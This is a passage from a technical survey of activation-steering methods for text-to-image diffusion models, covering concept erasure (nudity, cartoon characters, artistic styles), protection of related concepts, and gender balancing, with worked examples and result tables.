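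Phrase length can also affect the direction. Li and colleagues sum the activations of the differing tokens, so pairing a two-token name with a four-token description introduces a difference that comes from the token count and is unrelated to either person. Ekin and Gandelsman avoid this by averaging over the tokens.

### Concepts that the prompt never names

A direction computed from prompts that name a concept might work only on prompts that also name it. I2P is a good test because only one of its 4,703 prompts contains the word "nudity". Konovalova and colleagues also searched for 133 related words and phrases and found at least one in only 72 prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT removed about 90% of the nudity detections for those 72 prompts and 73% for the rest. The split is partly an estimate, but it suggests that steering still works, though less completely, on prompts without these words.

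Indirect descriptions of Snoopy gave similar results. "Charlie Brown's dog" normally produces images with a CLIP score of 24.6 for "Snoopy", and SHIFT reduced this to 17.0. For "Schulz's beagle character", the score fell from 22.4 to 14.2. When the prompt named Snoopy, the steered images scored 14.4.

CASteer also works on prompts that describe a concept without naming it, probably because it detects the concept in the activations of image patches instead of comparing prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues generated images from phrases like "a mouse from Disneyland" and showed people a CASteer image beside one from SPM, a method that trains small adapters. People saw less of Mickey Mouse in the CASteer image in 84% of comparisons and in the SPM image in 2%. When the prompts named Mickey, CASteer's figure fell to 58%, mostly because both methods succeeded more often.

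Li and colleagues' results show that the choice of test prompts can make a method look much better. CA, one of the weight-changing methods from UnlearnCanvas, cut the nudity score on FLUX.1-dev by 88% on the prompts that GPT-4o wrote, which presumably ask for nudity fairly directly, but by only 30% on I2P. Their steering vector cut the score by 94% and 91%, respectively.

SHIFT's factor c is a weak point here. It compares the prompt with the concept's name and switches off the per-token steering when the two embeddings are unrelated, even if the model goes on to draw the concept. This protects ordinary prompts, but an attacker could exploit it. Konovalova and colleagues state that they didn't test prompts optimised to evade the method. Li and colleagues did use adversarial prompts, and their vector reduced the nudity score on the Ring-A-Bell set from 0.435 to 0.057. However, those prompts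 came from existing collections and weren't written to evade this defence.

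## Keeping a direction from changing related concepts

A direction found from prompt pairs with and without Snoopy captures all of his features, including those he shares with other cartoon characters. The pairs don't separate the shared features from the ones unique to him, so suppressing the direction can also damage images of Mickey Mouse, and more pairs of this kind won't help. Confounded image sets, described earlier, cause a similar problem, but here the shared features are part of the concept.

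### The problem in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two components. The unit direction for the target concept is f = (0.8, 0.6), and a retained concept has the direction r = (1, 0). A patch that shows only the retained concept has the activation (5, 0). Its inner product with f is 4, so subtracting its projection on f gives

(5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, −2.4)

Almost two thirds of the retained concept is gone, and the patch has gained a second component that the rest of the network may not process correctly.

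Steering only along the part of f perpendicular to r protects the retained concept but removes only some of the target signal. The perpendicular part is (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. The retained activation (5, 0) has no component along this direction, so it doesn't change. A patch showing the target, (4, 3), becomes (4, 0), whereas subtracting its projection on f would reduce it to (0, 0). Its inner product with f falls from 5 to 3.2, so 64% of the target signal remains.

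Haas and colleagues did much the same when they projected gender out of a smile direction. This projection requires knowing r, which a single contrast between the target and its absence can't provide.

### RASteer: a list of concepts to keep

*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often CASteer edits the wrong patches. CASteer edits a patch if its activation points along the target direction. At the default threshold, 65% of activations from retained concepts triggered the edit, while 21% of the target's activations did not. A higher threshold would spare more retained concepts but miss more of the target. In one example from the paper, erasing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

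RASteer asks the user for a list of concepts to keep. For every layer and denoising step, it then works as follows:

1. Compute a direction for the target and one for each retained concept, all from prompt pairs.
2. Find perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span the retained directions. (A singular value decomposition does this.)
3. Split the target direction into a shared part, Σ aᵢuᵢ with aᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, f⟩, and a part specific to the target, f − Σ aᵢuᵢ.
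4. Subtract a fraction λ of the shared part from f, and scale the result to length 1. This is the new steering direction d.

With λ = 0 this is CASteer, and with λ = 1 it is the full remedy from the example. Full removal turned out to be too cautious, and in one of their examples Snoopy was still recognisable after he was supposed to be gone. Wu and colleagues therefore set λ from the overlap o, which is the share of f's squared length that lies among the retained directions:

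o = Σ aᵢ², λ = 1 − o

In the example, o is 0.64 and λ is 0.36, which gives d ≈ (0.65, 0.76). Subtracting the projection on d moves the target from (4, 3) to about (0.83, −0.71), which leaves little along f. The retained activation moves from (5, 0) to (2.89, −2.47), only a little better than with f itself. So the rule does little to protect the retained concept when the two overlap this much. It works better when they overlap less. If o is 0.04, λ is 0.96, and the steering direction's component among the retained concepts shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

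The table shows the results of erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The percentages measure how often CLIP recognised each character, and the FID compares the steered images with unsteered ones of the same character.

| Character | Unsteered | CASteer | RASteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snoopy (erased) | 98.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Mickey Mouse | 99.6% | 94.6%, FID 180 | 99.6%, FID 82 |
| SpongeBob | 99.6% | 92.5%, FID 135 | 98.8%, FID 84 |
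| Pikachu | 99.6% | 100%, FID 66 | 100%, FID 46 |

The geometry predicts the smaller changes to the other characters. The better erasure of Snoopy is more surprising, because f already removes the target completely in the example, so no other direction can do better. Erasure probably improves because the method also uses the direction to choose which patches to edit, and d may pick out Snoopy's patches more reliably.

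The results for styles were less clear. Both methods reduced recognition of Van Gogh to about a third, and RASteer changed the other artists' styles less, with an FID of 79 for Picasso, compared with 200 for CASteer. By CLIP score, though, RASteer's images stayed somewhat closer to Van Gogh (23.4, compared with 20.4 for CASteer). On Stable Diffusion v2.1, RASteer erased Van Gogh better than CASteer but changed all three retained artists' styles more, and recognition of Hokusai fell to 91.7%, compared with 96.7% for CASteer. This may be because RASteer ran at a strength of 3 on that model instead of its usual 2.

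In the nudity test on the I2P prompts, RASteer left 13 detections of exposed body parts and CASteer left 24, compared with 612 without steering. The difference between the methods is too small to mean much, since it is smaller than the difference between this CASteer result and the 7 detections reported in CASteer's own paper. Images from everyday captions changed a bit less with RASteer than with CASteer (an LPIPS distance from the unsteered images of 0.304, compared with 0.351).

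Those captions are also the main test of whether RASteer preserves concepts it wasn't told to preserve, because the concepts it preserved so well in the character and style tests were ones it had been given.

### MidSteer: statistics instead of a list

Another way to protect other concepts is to look at how activations vary in general. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) builds on LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues for erasing a concept from a representation.

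LEACE begins with a definition of erasure. Let X be an activation, and let Z be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. If every component of X has zero covariance with Z, then no linear predictor can guess Z from X any better than by always giving the average, at least as measured by squared error. For a single concept, this just means that activations with the concept and activations without it have the same mean. Many edits would achieve that, including one that sets every activation to zero. Among all affine edits, which multiply the activation by a matrix A and add a constant vector b, LEACE picks the one that disturbs the activations least:

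minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0

For one concept, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the solution simplifies to

h' = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

Here δ is the difference of means and μ is the average of all activations. The factor in square brackets measures how much of the concept h contains, and the edit removes that much along δ. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to components that vary a lot. If μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the ordinary projection. Subtracting a projection is therefore the least disruptive edit only if activations vary equally in all directions.

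In the two-dimensional example, let δ point along f, and suppose activations have mean zero and uncorrelated components with variances 4 and 0.25. The large variance means that the first component represents many different things across many images. For the retained activation (5, 0), the measured amount is now 0.625 instead of 4, and the edit gives (4.5, −0.375). The target (4, 3) still goes to (0, 0). Using the covariance therefore achieves what the right-angle method couldn't, without requiring r to be specified. It helps only because the retained concept lies along a direction in which activations vary a lot.

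MidSteer applies this idea to replacing one concept with another, such as a horse with a motorcycle. The usual method computes a direction from motorcycle to horse and subtracts twice the projection onto it. This reverses negative components as well as positive ones, so motorcycles also turn into horses. LEACE-Switch, which the same paper derives, uses the covariance as LEACE does, but it also swaps the concepts in both directions because it requires the covariance with the label to change sign.

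MidSteer has a different requirement. After the edit, activations must relate to the label "horse" as the original ones related to the label "motorcycle". For a single pair of concepts this gives

h' = h + [aᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)] (c − a)

where a is the covariance of the activations with the horse label and c is their covariance with the motorcycle label. The edit measures the amount of horse and exchanges it for the same amount of motorcycle. An activation that measures zero for horse doesn't change, which should apply to most motorcycles. If c is zero, nothing replaces the horse, and the formula is LEACE again.

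Gaintseva and colleagues tested the three methods on SDXL with 80 prompt templates and ten seeds each. The first two columns of numbers are CLIP scores for "motorcycle". The FIDs are measured between steered and unsteered images.

| Method | Horse prompts | Motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycles | FID, cows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
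| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turn horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer leaves images from motorcycle prompts unchanged. The two methods that use the covariance change cows much less than the third does, so most of that improvement comes from the covariance and very little from MidSteer's new requirement.

The comparison is a bit unfair to CASteer. The test subtracts twice the projection whatever its sign, while CASteer normally skips patches whose component along the direction is negative. That rule would probably have prevented the mirror effect on motorcycles.

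A harder test was to replace violence with peace while leaving other concepts, including anger, unchanged. At the highest strength, MidSteer also made images from prompts about anger more peaceful, raising their CLIP score for "peace" from 48.8 to 57.8. It still compares well with the other methods at a similar effect on violence. At a strength of 2, MidSteer's images from prompts about violence had a peace score of 59.0, and the FID for anger was 83. CASteer needed a strength of 4 to reach 59.9, and its FID for anger was 123. The covariance reduces the damage to anger, but a concept so close to violence still changes.

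MidSteer needs 1,000 prompts for each concept, which take about a minute to process on an H100. It also needs an estimate of Σ, which in the experiments came from 50,000 samples on prompts unrelated to the steered concepts. This estimate took less than 15 minutes for the image model SANA and is needed only once per model. In a check on a language model, using more than 5,000 prompts made little difference.

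### Setting the strength for each input

RASteer and MidSteer change the direction or the way an edit measures the concept. It's also possible to keep the direction and decide for each input how much of it to apply, as SHIFT does when it adjusts its strength to the prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, turned this into an add-on for any steering method. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, the add-on uses

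h' = (1 − g) h + g T(h)

where g, between 0 and 1, is the output of a small detector for the concept. Each layer has its own detector, a logistic regression trained on activations from two sets of prompts. The source set contains the concept, and the control set represents everything that should stay as it is. (A third set shows the desired result and helps to determine T.) Each set has only 32 prompts. With so few examples and thousands of components, a classifier could separate the sets by chance, so training first reduces the activations to a few principal components. It uses the average activation of each prompt, because nobody has labelled individual patches, but at generation time the detector scores every patch separately.

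The image test used a harmless stand-in for a safety filter, which was meant to blur pictures containing a chosen concept and leave all others sharp. The concepts were bananas, phones, castles, apples, astronauts and elephants. The image model, DMD2, generates a picture in one step. Increasing the strength of ordinary steering blurred images with and without the concept equally. With the detectors, the blur mostly affected images with the concept, but it usually covered the whole picture instead of just the part showing the concept, perhaps because the detectors had learned from averages.

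The test used 16 unseen prompts with each concept and 16 without. The prompts without the concept were about unrelated things and were the same for all six concepts, so the test doesn't show whether the banana detector would also respond to a lemon, which is the kind of mistake that matters for related concepts. A detector also can't help when the target and a retained concept appear in the same patch. In the earlier example, adding the target (4, 3) and the retained concept (5, 0) gives (9, 3). The detector should respond because the target is present, and subtracting the projection on f then leaves (1.8, −2.4), which is what the retained concept became without any protection.

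### EquiSteer: steering only when the prompt leaves a choice

Sometimes the same concept should change in one image and stay in the next. Asked for "a photo of a nurse", Stable Diffusion v1.5 draws a man in 0.7% of images. Somebody who wants a more even mix still expects "a photo of a male nurse" to show a man. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, handle both cases with vectors for "male" and "female" in the cross-attention outputs. The vectors come from 126 prompt pairs such as "a boy on a beach" and "a girl on a beach". The list also pairs "an old man" with "an old woman", so age should largely cancel. For each image, the method takes these steps:

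1. At one chosen layer in the first denoising step, find the patch whose activation extends furthest along each gender vector. If either value exceeds a threshold, assume that the prompt specifies a gender and generate the image normally.
2. Otherwise, pick male or female at random with equal probability.
3. At every later edit, remove whatever the activation already has along the gender vectors.
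4. Add the vector for the chosen gender, as strongly as it typically appears when a prompt names that gender, and rescale the activation to its original length.

For images of a nurse, the method suppresses the female cues that the model adds on its own, and it adds male cues to about half of the images. It chooses randomly for each image, so it doesn't have to balance a whole batch.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight professions with 1,000 images each. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.403 to 0.051, where 0.5 would mean that every profession was shown with only one gender. The share of men in images of nurses rose to 43.2%, and the share of women in images of CEOs rose from 3.0% to 48.3%. The best earlier methods reached 0.167 on average distance.

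Removing the gender cues before adding new ones improved the balance but also made the method override prompts that name a gender. The table shows this using the same measure, distance from an even split. For prompts that ask for a man or a woman, higher is better, and 0.5 means every image shows the requested gender.

| Steps used | Neutral prompts (lower is better) | "Female" prompts | "Male" prompts |
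| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add only | 0.165 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
| Remove and add | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| Remove and add, with the threshold | 0.051 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

The threshold is halfway between the average value for prompts that name a gender and the average for prompts that don't. Calibration used two professions outside the test, cleaner and counselor, with ten seeds per prompt. Because a single decision applies to the whole image, the method can't properly handle a scene in which one person's gender is specified and another's is not. On SANA, the imbalance fell by 80% for the standard prompts but only by 48% for prompts with several people or more complex scenes.

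### Does curation come back?

Each method needs something beyond the target concept:

| Method | Extra information | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RASteer | Names of retained concepts, with prompt pairs for each | The listed concepts |
| MidSteer | Covariance of activations over a broad set of prompts | Whatever uses directions in which those activations vary a lot |
| Dynamically scaled steering | 32 control prompts and a detector per layer | Inputs that the detectors can tell from the target |
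| EquiSteer | Prompts that do and don't name a gender, and a threshold | Prompts that name a gender |

None of this requires collecting photographs, and listing a concept to retain, such as "Mickey Mouse", is quick. But making the list still involves some of the work of curation, because somebody has to foresee which concepts the edit will damage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that concepts poorly represented in the list may still be damaged.

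Protecting the listed concepts can do more damage to unlisted ones. Suppose an unlisted concept has the direction (0, 1) and a patch has the activation (0, 5). Subtracting the activation's projection on f gives (−2.4, 3.2), which keeps part of the concept. Steering at right angles to r, to protect the retained concept, gives (0, 0), which removes the unlisted concept entirely. The effect should be much weaker in real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of components, but rescaling the direction to length 1 always puts more weight on whatever the list didn't cover.

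A very long list of retained concepts is a problem too, because it leaves less of the target direction to steer with. If the retained directions were random, k of them in a layer with d components would contain on average k/d of the target direction's squared length. The smallest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 320 components, so three retained characters would contain about 1% of it by chance, and 100 would contain about 31%. Related concepts overlap more than random ones, so they leave even less.

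Using the covariance removes the need for a list of concepts to protect, but it protects common concepts more than rare ones. A concept that appears with a length of 5 in one out of 1,000 activations adds only about 0.025 to the variance along its direction, a tenth of the smaller variance in the example. MidSteer would therefore barely protect a little-known artist unless someone added prompts for that artist to the sample, which would mean keeping a list again.

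A sensible compromise would be to use the model to draw up the list of concepts to preserve. One could compute directions for a few hundred common concepts, measure how much each overlaps with the target, and keep only the closest. CASteer needs seven minutes for a character on SDXL, so 100 directions would take about 12 hours at that rate, and they could be reused for every later target. A person would still have to choose the candidates and remove any closely related concepts that should be erased along with the target.

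## Fitting a direction to images the model generates itself

The vectors in the last two sections are averages of activations recorded for prompt pairs, calculated without checking how they change the image. Another approach is to start with the desired effect and search for a vector that produces it. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this with a method they call self-discovery, which uses images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and needs no labelled photographs or classifier.

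### Leaving a word out of the prompt

To find a direction for "female", they go through these steps:

1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt that names the attribute, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Pair each image with a prompt that leaves the attribute out, here "a photo of a person".
3. Pick an image, add noise for a random timestep, and let the frozen model predict that noise from the shorter prompt, with a vector v added to its activations in h-space (the narrowest layer of the U-Net).
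4. Adjust v slightly to reduce the error, and go back to step 3. Stop after 10,000 rounds.

The loss is the usual one for training a diffusion model, except that only v can change:

L(v) = E ‖ε − ε(xₜ, t, y⁻, v)‖²

Here y⁻ is the shorter prompt, and E is the average over images, timesteps and noise. The vector has 1,280 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 81,920 numbers, and is the same at every timestep. During generation, the sampler adds the vector without scaling it, so there is no strength to tune.

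The direction v comes to represent "female" because that corrects the model's error on the training images. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image, and squared error is minimized by guessing the average of all the images that could lie behind the noise. Suppose that at a high noise level, the model given "a person" expects a woman half the time. Its guess then averages over men and women equally, but all the training images show women, and only v can correct the difference. At low noise the woman is already visible, so v has little left to correct.

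The same arithmetic applies to everything else the shorter prompt doesn't specify. If 80% of the generated women have long hair, but only 45% of people generated from the shorter prompt do, v can also reduce the error by making hair longer. Generating more images won't help, because they will have the same proportions. So the model's stereotype of a woman becomes part of the direction, much as umbrellas became part of the "rainy" direction with the prompt pairs.

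One advantage of generated images over photographs is that v learns less of their framing. When Li, Shen and colleagues fitted vectors to CelebA photographs with the prompt "a face", the vectors added smiles and glasses but also changed other parts of the picture. CelebA faces sit in the centre of the frame, and the prompt alone doesn't lead Stable Diffusion to predict that, so v learned the framing too. It could do this because it has separate values for each position on the grid. When the model generates the images itself, its prediction for the shorter prompt already includes most of its usual framing.

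### Balancing gender and race

To make the mix of images fairer, the sampler adds the male or the female vector with equal probability. Li, Shen and colleagues tested this on 36 professions from WinoBias, a benchmark of occupational gender stereotypes. They generated 150 images per profession and used CLIP to classify gender and race. A harder version adds "successful" to every prompt. The table shows the average deviation ratio, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if all images show the same group. UCE is one of the weight-editing methods from UnlearnCanvas.

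| Test | Unsteered | UCE | Self-discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, "successful" | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, "successful" | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The vectors came only from prompts about a "person", yet they work for most professions, and they work much better than UCE when the wording changes. The gender imbalance score for doctors fell from 0.92 to 0.00. The vectors did worst on some of the strongest stereotypes. The score fell only from 1.00 to 0.62 for nurses and from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers, so about 81% and 90% of the images still showed one gender. This may be because the method doesn't first remove the model's own gender cues, a step that improved the balance in EquiSteer.

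Separately trained vectors can be combined. The average gender deviation was 0.17 with the gender vector alone and 0.12 with an age vector added. A vector for "running", learned from generated images of dogs, also worked on images of cats and people.

### Learning the opposite of a harmful concept

To suppress sexual content, Li, Shen and colleagues learned an "anti-sexual" vector and added it, which worked better than learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with the negative prompt "sexual", then fitted v to those images using the same prompt without the negative prompt, so v had to reproduce the negative prompt's effect. On the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, 37.5% of images were inappropriate without steering, 29.8% with the "sexual" vector subtracted and 21.7% with the "anti-sexual" vector added.

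They suggest that subtracting a vector extrapolates into a direction that training never tested. The second approach also has the practical benefit that its training images are meant to be harmless.

On all of I2P, the anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors together reduced the share of inappropriate images from 41% to 27%. Safe Latent Diffusion alone reduced it to 20%, and combining it with the vectors reduced it to 16%. On everyday captions, the vectors raised the FID from 14.1 to 16.0 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 31.0. Adding vectors for more kinds of harm removed more harmful content but made the images match their prompts less closely.

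The vectors also help with prompts that ask for safe content in words the model handles badly, such as "an exciting Halloween party, no violence". On a set of such prompts, adding the matching vector reduced the share of violent images from 45.5% to 32.0% and of sexual images from 43.0% to 26.4%.

### What fitting gains over averaging

A fitted vector has to improve the model's prediction, which depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. The best evidence that this matters is the comparison by Meral and colleagues in the first section, where the averaged and fitted vectors came from the same pair of models. Li, Shen and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with a plain difference of means over the same generated images, so it's unclear how much of their result depended on the optimisation.

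Fitting also takes far more compute. About 200 images were enough for gender, and adding more made little difference. At 50 sampling steps with guidance, generating 200 images takes 20,000 passes through the network, and the fit takes another 10,000 forward passes plus the backward passes. By comparison, Konovalova and colleagues record the activations for 20 prompt pairs in 40 passes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, object that self-discovery needs many images and that reconstructing them may add background noise. (The training images may also have the exaggerated look that strong guidance gives, and v could learn that too.) They first tried subtracting the embeddings of two contrasting prompts, but this changed much else in the picture. They then fitted a text-embedding direction d so that the model's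 prediction for "a person" plus d matches its guided prediction for "a male person":

ε(xₜ, t, c + d) ≈ ε(xₜ, t) + w (ε(xₜ, t, c₀) − ε(xₜ, t))

In this formula, c is the base prompt, c₀ names the target and w is the guidance strength. The training target is the model's own prediction instead of the noise added to a finished image. Changing the plus sign before w to a minus trains d to move away from a concept. The training target is then guidance with its sign flipped, so d may also keep pushing the image away from the concept after the concept is gone.

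Newer transformer models have no h-space, so the direction has to be fitted elsewhere. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for suitable layers by running two prompts from the same seed, copying one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measuring how close the resulting image is to the second run's image. It then learns directions for gender and race, and adds them only at the few layers that matter most and only during part of the sampling process. It uses learned directions rather than raw activation differences to exclude incidental variation.

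Meral and colleagues instead fit vectors throughout the network, with a separate set for each group of denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, these vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total. Unlike the h-space grid, they have no separate values for different parts of the picture.

### When steering reaches what prompts can't

Self-discovery assumes that the model can generate the concept when prompted. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, studied cases where prompts fail. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on synthetic images so they could control the training data exactly.

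Every picture shows one coloured shape partly covering another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There are three shapes and three colours, and the two shapes in a picture never share a colour, which gives 54 combinations. The balanced dataset has 1,000 pictures of each. The reachability of a combination is the share of generated images that classifiers judge to show it, averaged over four models.

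One experiment compared plain prompting with steering by a vector added either to the text embedding or in h-space. Both vectors start at zero and are trained for 5,000 steps on pictures of the target combination, using the same loss as in self-discovery.

On balanced data, prompts and text-embedding vectors both reached the target more than 90% of the time. The h-space vectors did worse as more of the four properties (two shapes and two colours) had to change from the starting prompt. This suggests that h-space suits small changes, such as a single attribute, better than a complete change of content. Most of the later tests therefore used a starting prompt that already described the target, so the vector only had to help the model follow it.

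To study rare concepts, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues gradually removed training images with a given property, such as a red shape at the back. Reachability fell slowly until about 1% of the dataset had the property, then steeply. The drop was smaller with steering. When the training data had red shapes in front but none at the back, prompts couldn't produce a red shape at the back, but steering sometimes did. When the missing property was a square in front, text-embedding vectors produced it in more than half of the images.

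**Tied concepts.** In another dataset, a shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts couldn't separate the two properties, but text-embedding vectors separated them moderately well. Adding pictures of blue shapes that weren't circles made such shapes much easier to generate. It also tended to help with circles in other colours, even though the dataset still had none.

Steering helped least when the captions left properties out. When captions described fewer than two of the four properties, average reachability was below 30% for every method. In these tests, the models mostly drew the captioned properties correctly, but their accuracy on the rest was close to chance.

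Prompts did best, ahead of steering, when only the target combination was missing from the training data and the model had seen all its parts in other combinations.

The results on real images were less clear-cut. Models trained on 16,000 CelebA faces showed a similar threshold near 1% for gender and hats. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted text-embedding vectors to 200 images per concept and compared the results by eye. The vector for "beaker" turned unrelated objects into beakers. The vector for a person walking left often had no effect, and sometimes turned the person to the right. "Walking left" appears in only 431 captions in a dataset close to the model's training data, compared with more than 3.4 million for "walking". Black-and-white rainbows came out as grey arcs, as something like wood grain, or not at all.

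All these vectors were fitted to images that contain the target combination, so steering used information that the prompts didn't provide. Because the weights stayed frozen, the success does show that the network could draw the combination. But the images had to be supplied. A short script can draw coloured shapes, and the images for Stable Diffusion came from public datasets and image generators. Self-discovery would have to generate such images from a prompt, which is what fails in these cases. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues list the need for these images as a limitation and note that they can be hard to find for real concepts.

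### Replacing a negative prompt that no longer works

Fine-tuning a model to forget a concept can cause a similar mismatch between words and pictures. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) took Stable Diffusion v1.4 models that had been fine-tuned with DUO to forget nudity or violence. They then added a second safeguard based on negative prompts, either Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE.

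They argue that fine-tuning makes a model unresponsive to the explicit words in a negative prompt, so the prompt barely changes the noise prediction and the guidance has almost nothing to subtract. The model can still produce the unwanted content, so some other text embedding must correspond to it.

They find that embedding with textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced to teach a model a new word from a few images. It freezes the network and fits the word's embedding with the same noise-prediction loss as above. Here the original model generated the images, 77 for nudity and 150 for violence, and the fit took about 15 minutes per fine-tuned model on a consumer graphics card. The recovered embedding then replaces the list of negative prompts, which had 17 phrases for nudity.

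The table shows the share of 95 adversarial prompts for which a detector found no nudity. The second number is the similarity to the original model's images, where 1 means identical. (Some loss of similarity is unavoidable, since the point is to change those images.)

| Safeguard | Light unlearning | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUO alone | 44.2%, 0.80 | 71.6%, 0.77 | 92.6%, 0.70 |
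| With SLD, negative prompts | 48.4%, 0.78 | 71.6%, 0.74 | 93.7%, 0.68 |
| With SLD, recovered embedding | 93.7%, 0.71 | 99.0%, 0.63 | 97.9%, 0.56 |
| With SAFREE, negative prompts | 56.8%, 0.68 | 68.4%, 0.67 | 84.2%, 0.65 |
| With SAFREE, recovered embedding | 94.7%, 0.63 | 95.8%, 0.59 | 96.8%, 0.56 |

Negative prompts added little to DUO and sometimes made it worse, while the recovered embedding improved it greatly. But stronger unlearning can also provide part of this gain. Light unlearning with SLD and the embedding scored 93.7% at a similarity of 0.71, almost the same as strong unlearning alone. The embedding's advantage is clearer at the top of the range, since a fourth, still stronger DUO model reached only 89.7%, at a similarity of 0.54.

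Negative prompts still helped somewhat with violence. With medium unlearning, a classifier rated 61.3% of images safe for DUO alone, 76.0% with SLD and negative prompts, and 88.0% with SLD and the embedding. Shin and colleagues call the benefit of negative prompts marginal because they also change the images more, and combining them with lighter unlearning gives about the same balance between safety and image change as DUO alone.

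One embedding may be enough for several related models. The nudity embedding from the strongly unlearned model also worked on the lightly unlearned one, where 90.5% of prompts were safe under SLD and 96.8% under SAFREE. All the models in this test shared a base model and fine-tuning method.

The method's drawback is that it needs a set of harmful images, whereas the anti-sexual vector does not. *ReNeg* (2024) learns a negative embedding using a reward model, which scores generated images automatically, and finds that an embedding learned on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also works in video models with the same text encoder. That embedding improves images in general and doesn't target a particular concept. Training with a reward model that penalised nudity could perhaps produce an embedding that suppresses it without a stored collection of harmful images, though the training would still generate some.

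## Finding directions without labels and naming them afterwards

Self-discovery still starts with a concept that somebody has named. Another approach is to start without a concept, find the directions along which a model's images vary, and then see what each one does. This requires no labelled images, but somebody has to go through the directions, which can take more work than labelling would have.

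### Principal components of h-space

Haas and colleagues generated random faces, saved the h-space activations and ran PCA on them separately for each denoising step. PCA finds perpendicular directions, called components, and ranks them by how much the activations vary along them. Each concept direction joins the components of the same rank from all steps. The leading directions included ones for pose, gender, age and smiling, and they work on any face the model generates.

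Because the components summarise a whole collection, they mostly make large changes. Haas and colleagues saw only one change confined to a single part of the face, the smile, and no component closed the eyes. The components also changed images from models trained on churches and bedrooms, but their effects were harder to describe.

PCA can also mix two attributes. Suppose age and glasses each have a variance of 1 and a positive covariance, because older people wear glasses more often. The first component is then (0.71, 0.71), which ages a face and adds glasses. The second is (0.71, −0.71), which ages it and removes glasses. This happens however small the covariance is. Adding the two components gives a pure age direction, but you would have to work out what each one does before you knew to add them.

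### Directions with the largest effect on one image

PCA measures how much activations vary, not how much they affect the image. To measure their effect, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the noise prediction with respect to the h-space activations.

Suppose there are only two activations, and they control how wide the mouth is open and how high the eyebrows are. Raising either activation by 1 opens the mouth by 2. Raising the first also lifts the eyebrows by 1, and raising the second lowers them by 1:

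J = [2 2; 1 −1]

A step of length 1 along the first activation changes the picture by (2, 1), which has length 2.24. A step of the same length along (0.71, 0.71) changes it by (2.83, 0), the largest change possible. That direction is the top singular vector of J, and a step along it opens the mouth without moving the eyebrows. A step along the second singular vector, (0.71, −0.71), moves the eyebrows by 1.41 without changing the mouth.

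The real matrix would have more than 6 billion entries per denoising step. Haas and colleagues avoid computing it. They start with a random vector, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale the result and repeat. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.86, 0.51), then (0.75, 0.66), then (0.72, 0.70). Automatic differentiation computes each product without storing J.

This method found directions for local edits that PCA had missed, such as closing the eyes and raising the eyebrows. Each direction comes from one image at one denoising step, but in the examples shown it had similar effects on other faces. A user can also mark a region, such as the eyes, and search only for directions that change it.

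In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied the same mathematics to an earlier part of the network. Their Jacobian describes how h-space responds to changes in the noisy image, and they edit the noisy image itself. Edits at the first denoising step changed coarse features such as hair length, while edits halfway through denoising changed make-up or wrinkles.

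Each of these directions is also specific to one image. At the first step, however, the leading directions of different images were similar, so Park and colleagues matched and averaged them to get directions that apply to all images. At later steps the variation is spread over more directions, which makes shared directions harder to find. In Stable Diffusion, the averaged directions work only for images generated from the same prompt, the method finds fewer directions, and some edits change the picture abruptly.

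Directions found without labels can still mix concepts, even though nobody chose a biased set of examples. One direction for long hair also turned a man into a woman, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small number of long-haired men in the training data.

### Training directions to be different

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained directions together with a network that has to tell them apart. Each round of training has four steps:

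1. Generate an image from random noise.
2. Pick a direction and a strength at random, and generate a second image from the same noise with that shift in h-space.
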